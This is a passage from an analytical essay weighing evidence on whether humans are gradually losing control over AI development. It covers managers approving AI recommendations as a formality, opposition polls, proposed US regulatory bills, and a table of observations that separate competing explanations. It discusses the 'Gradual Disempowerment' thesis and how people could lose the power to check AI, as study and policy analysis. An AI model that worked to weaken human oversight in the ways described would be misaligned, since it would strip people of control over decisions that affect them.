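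The other measures would be better evidence of control, but they are harder to obtain. The accounts of Marlow, the invented insurer, would show what it paid its staff, but probably not how many of its decisions a manager could have reversed. A company could find out by occasionally having managers decide without seeing the AI's recommendation, then comparing those decisions with the ones they make after seeing it. If managers always approve the recommendations they see but often decide differently without them, their approval is a formality.

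### Whether opposition is growing

Jedlička criticised accounts of lost control for leaving out opposing feedback, and some opposition clearly exists. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view and only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. In July, according to Constantin, 1,134 staff at AI companies called for action on the pace of development. Their open letter, quoted by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

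Members of Congress have also responded. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- The *FRONTIER Act*, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The *MONITOR Act* would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
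- The *SAFE AI Act*, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Opposition counts as balancing feedback only if it grows as the problem grows and then changes what companies or governments do. A single poll can't show whether opposition is growing. Many respondents may be worried about their jobs or electricity bills rather than losing control, though a law they support for those reasons could still slow AI down. The lawsuits and legislative bills are better evidence, because they require effort and could legally bind someone. They don't yet show that the feedback is strong enough. If developers' models improved as much in the next 18 months as they have in the last 18, a law that took effect then would regulate very different systems from today's.

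*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that opposition will lose force only later, so strong opposition today is compatible with it. If the paper is right, strikes and boycotts should fail more often in industries where AI can do most of the work than in other industries, even when the same number of people take part. If laws kept working after strikes stopped working, that would count against the claim that people's political power depends on their labour.

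### Observations that separate the accounts

| Observation | Accounts that it fits | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| AI kept improving after OpenAI's pause | All four | Almost nothing |
| Anthropic dropped its pause commitments | Race incentives, deliberate choice | The idea that the rules changed only because a cautious company failed |
| Anthropic waits 14 days alone but wants 60 to 90 for everyone | Race incentives, or a leader protecting its position | The claim that developers want maximum speed whatever their rivals do |
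| Kimi K3.1 Pro led its ranking with less hacking material | Deliberate choice, weak selection | The claim that all restraint is ruinous |
| Nearly twenty states turned back from nuclear weapons | Deliberate choice, changed incentives | The claim that military competition leaves no options |
| American employees receive 49.6% of national income | Selection, gradual disempowerment, deliberate choice, and causes unrelated to AI | Little, without figures for individual companies |
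| People help with 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind | All four | The claim that developers no longer need people |

Most of the weak rows are weak because they describe a total that several processes can produce. The stronger rows compare what an actor does alone with what it does, or asks for, when others are bound too.

A law that bound all American developers would make that comparison much clearer. If Anthropic and OpenAI waited the full 60 to 90 days, stopped lobbying for exceptions and moved staff to safety work, fear of rivals would look like the main reason for their earlier speed. If they relabelled new models as minor updates to avoid the wait, desire for speed would look more important. The law would have to include inspections, or observers couldn't tell whether developers were complying or hiding violations. Foreign competition would remain, so developers could still use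 it as an excuse for haste. Comparing developers that face Chinese rivals in their main markets with those that don't might help test that excuse.

Lawsuits may provide more direct evidence sooner. In American cases, each side can usually demand relevant internal documents from the other, and several of the cases against AI developers concern what the companies knew and could have done. Executives who have already released a model have good reason to remember it as their only option, so the most useful documents would be those written before the decision, which might list alternatives.
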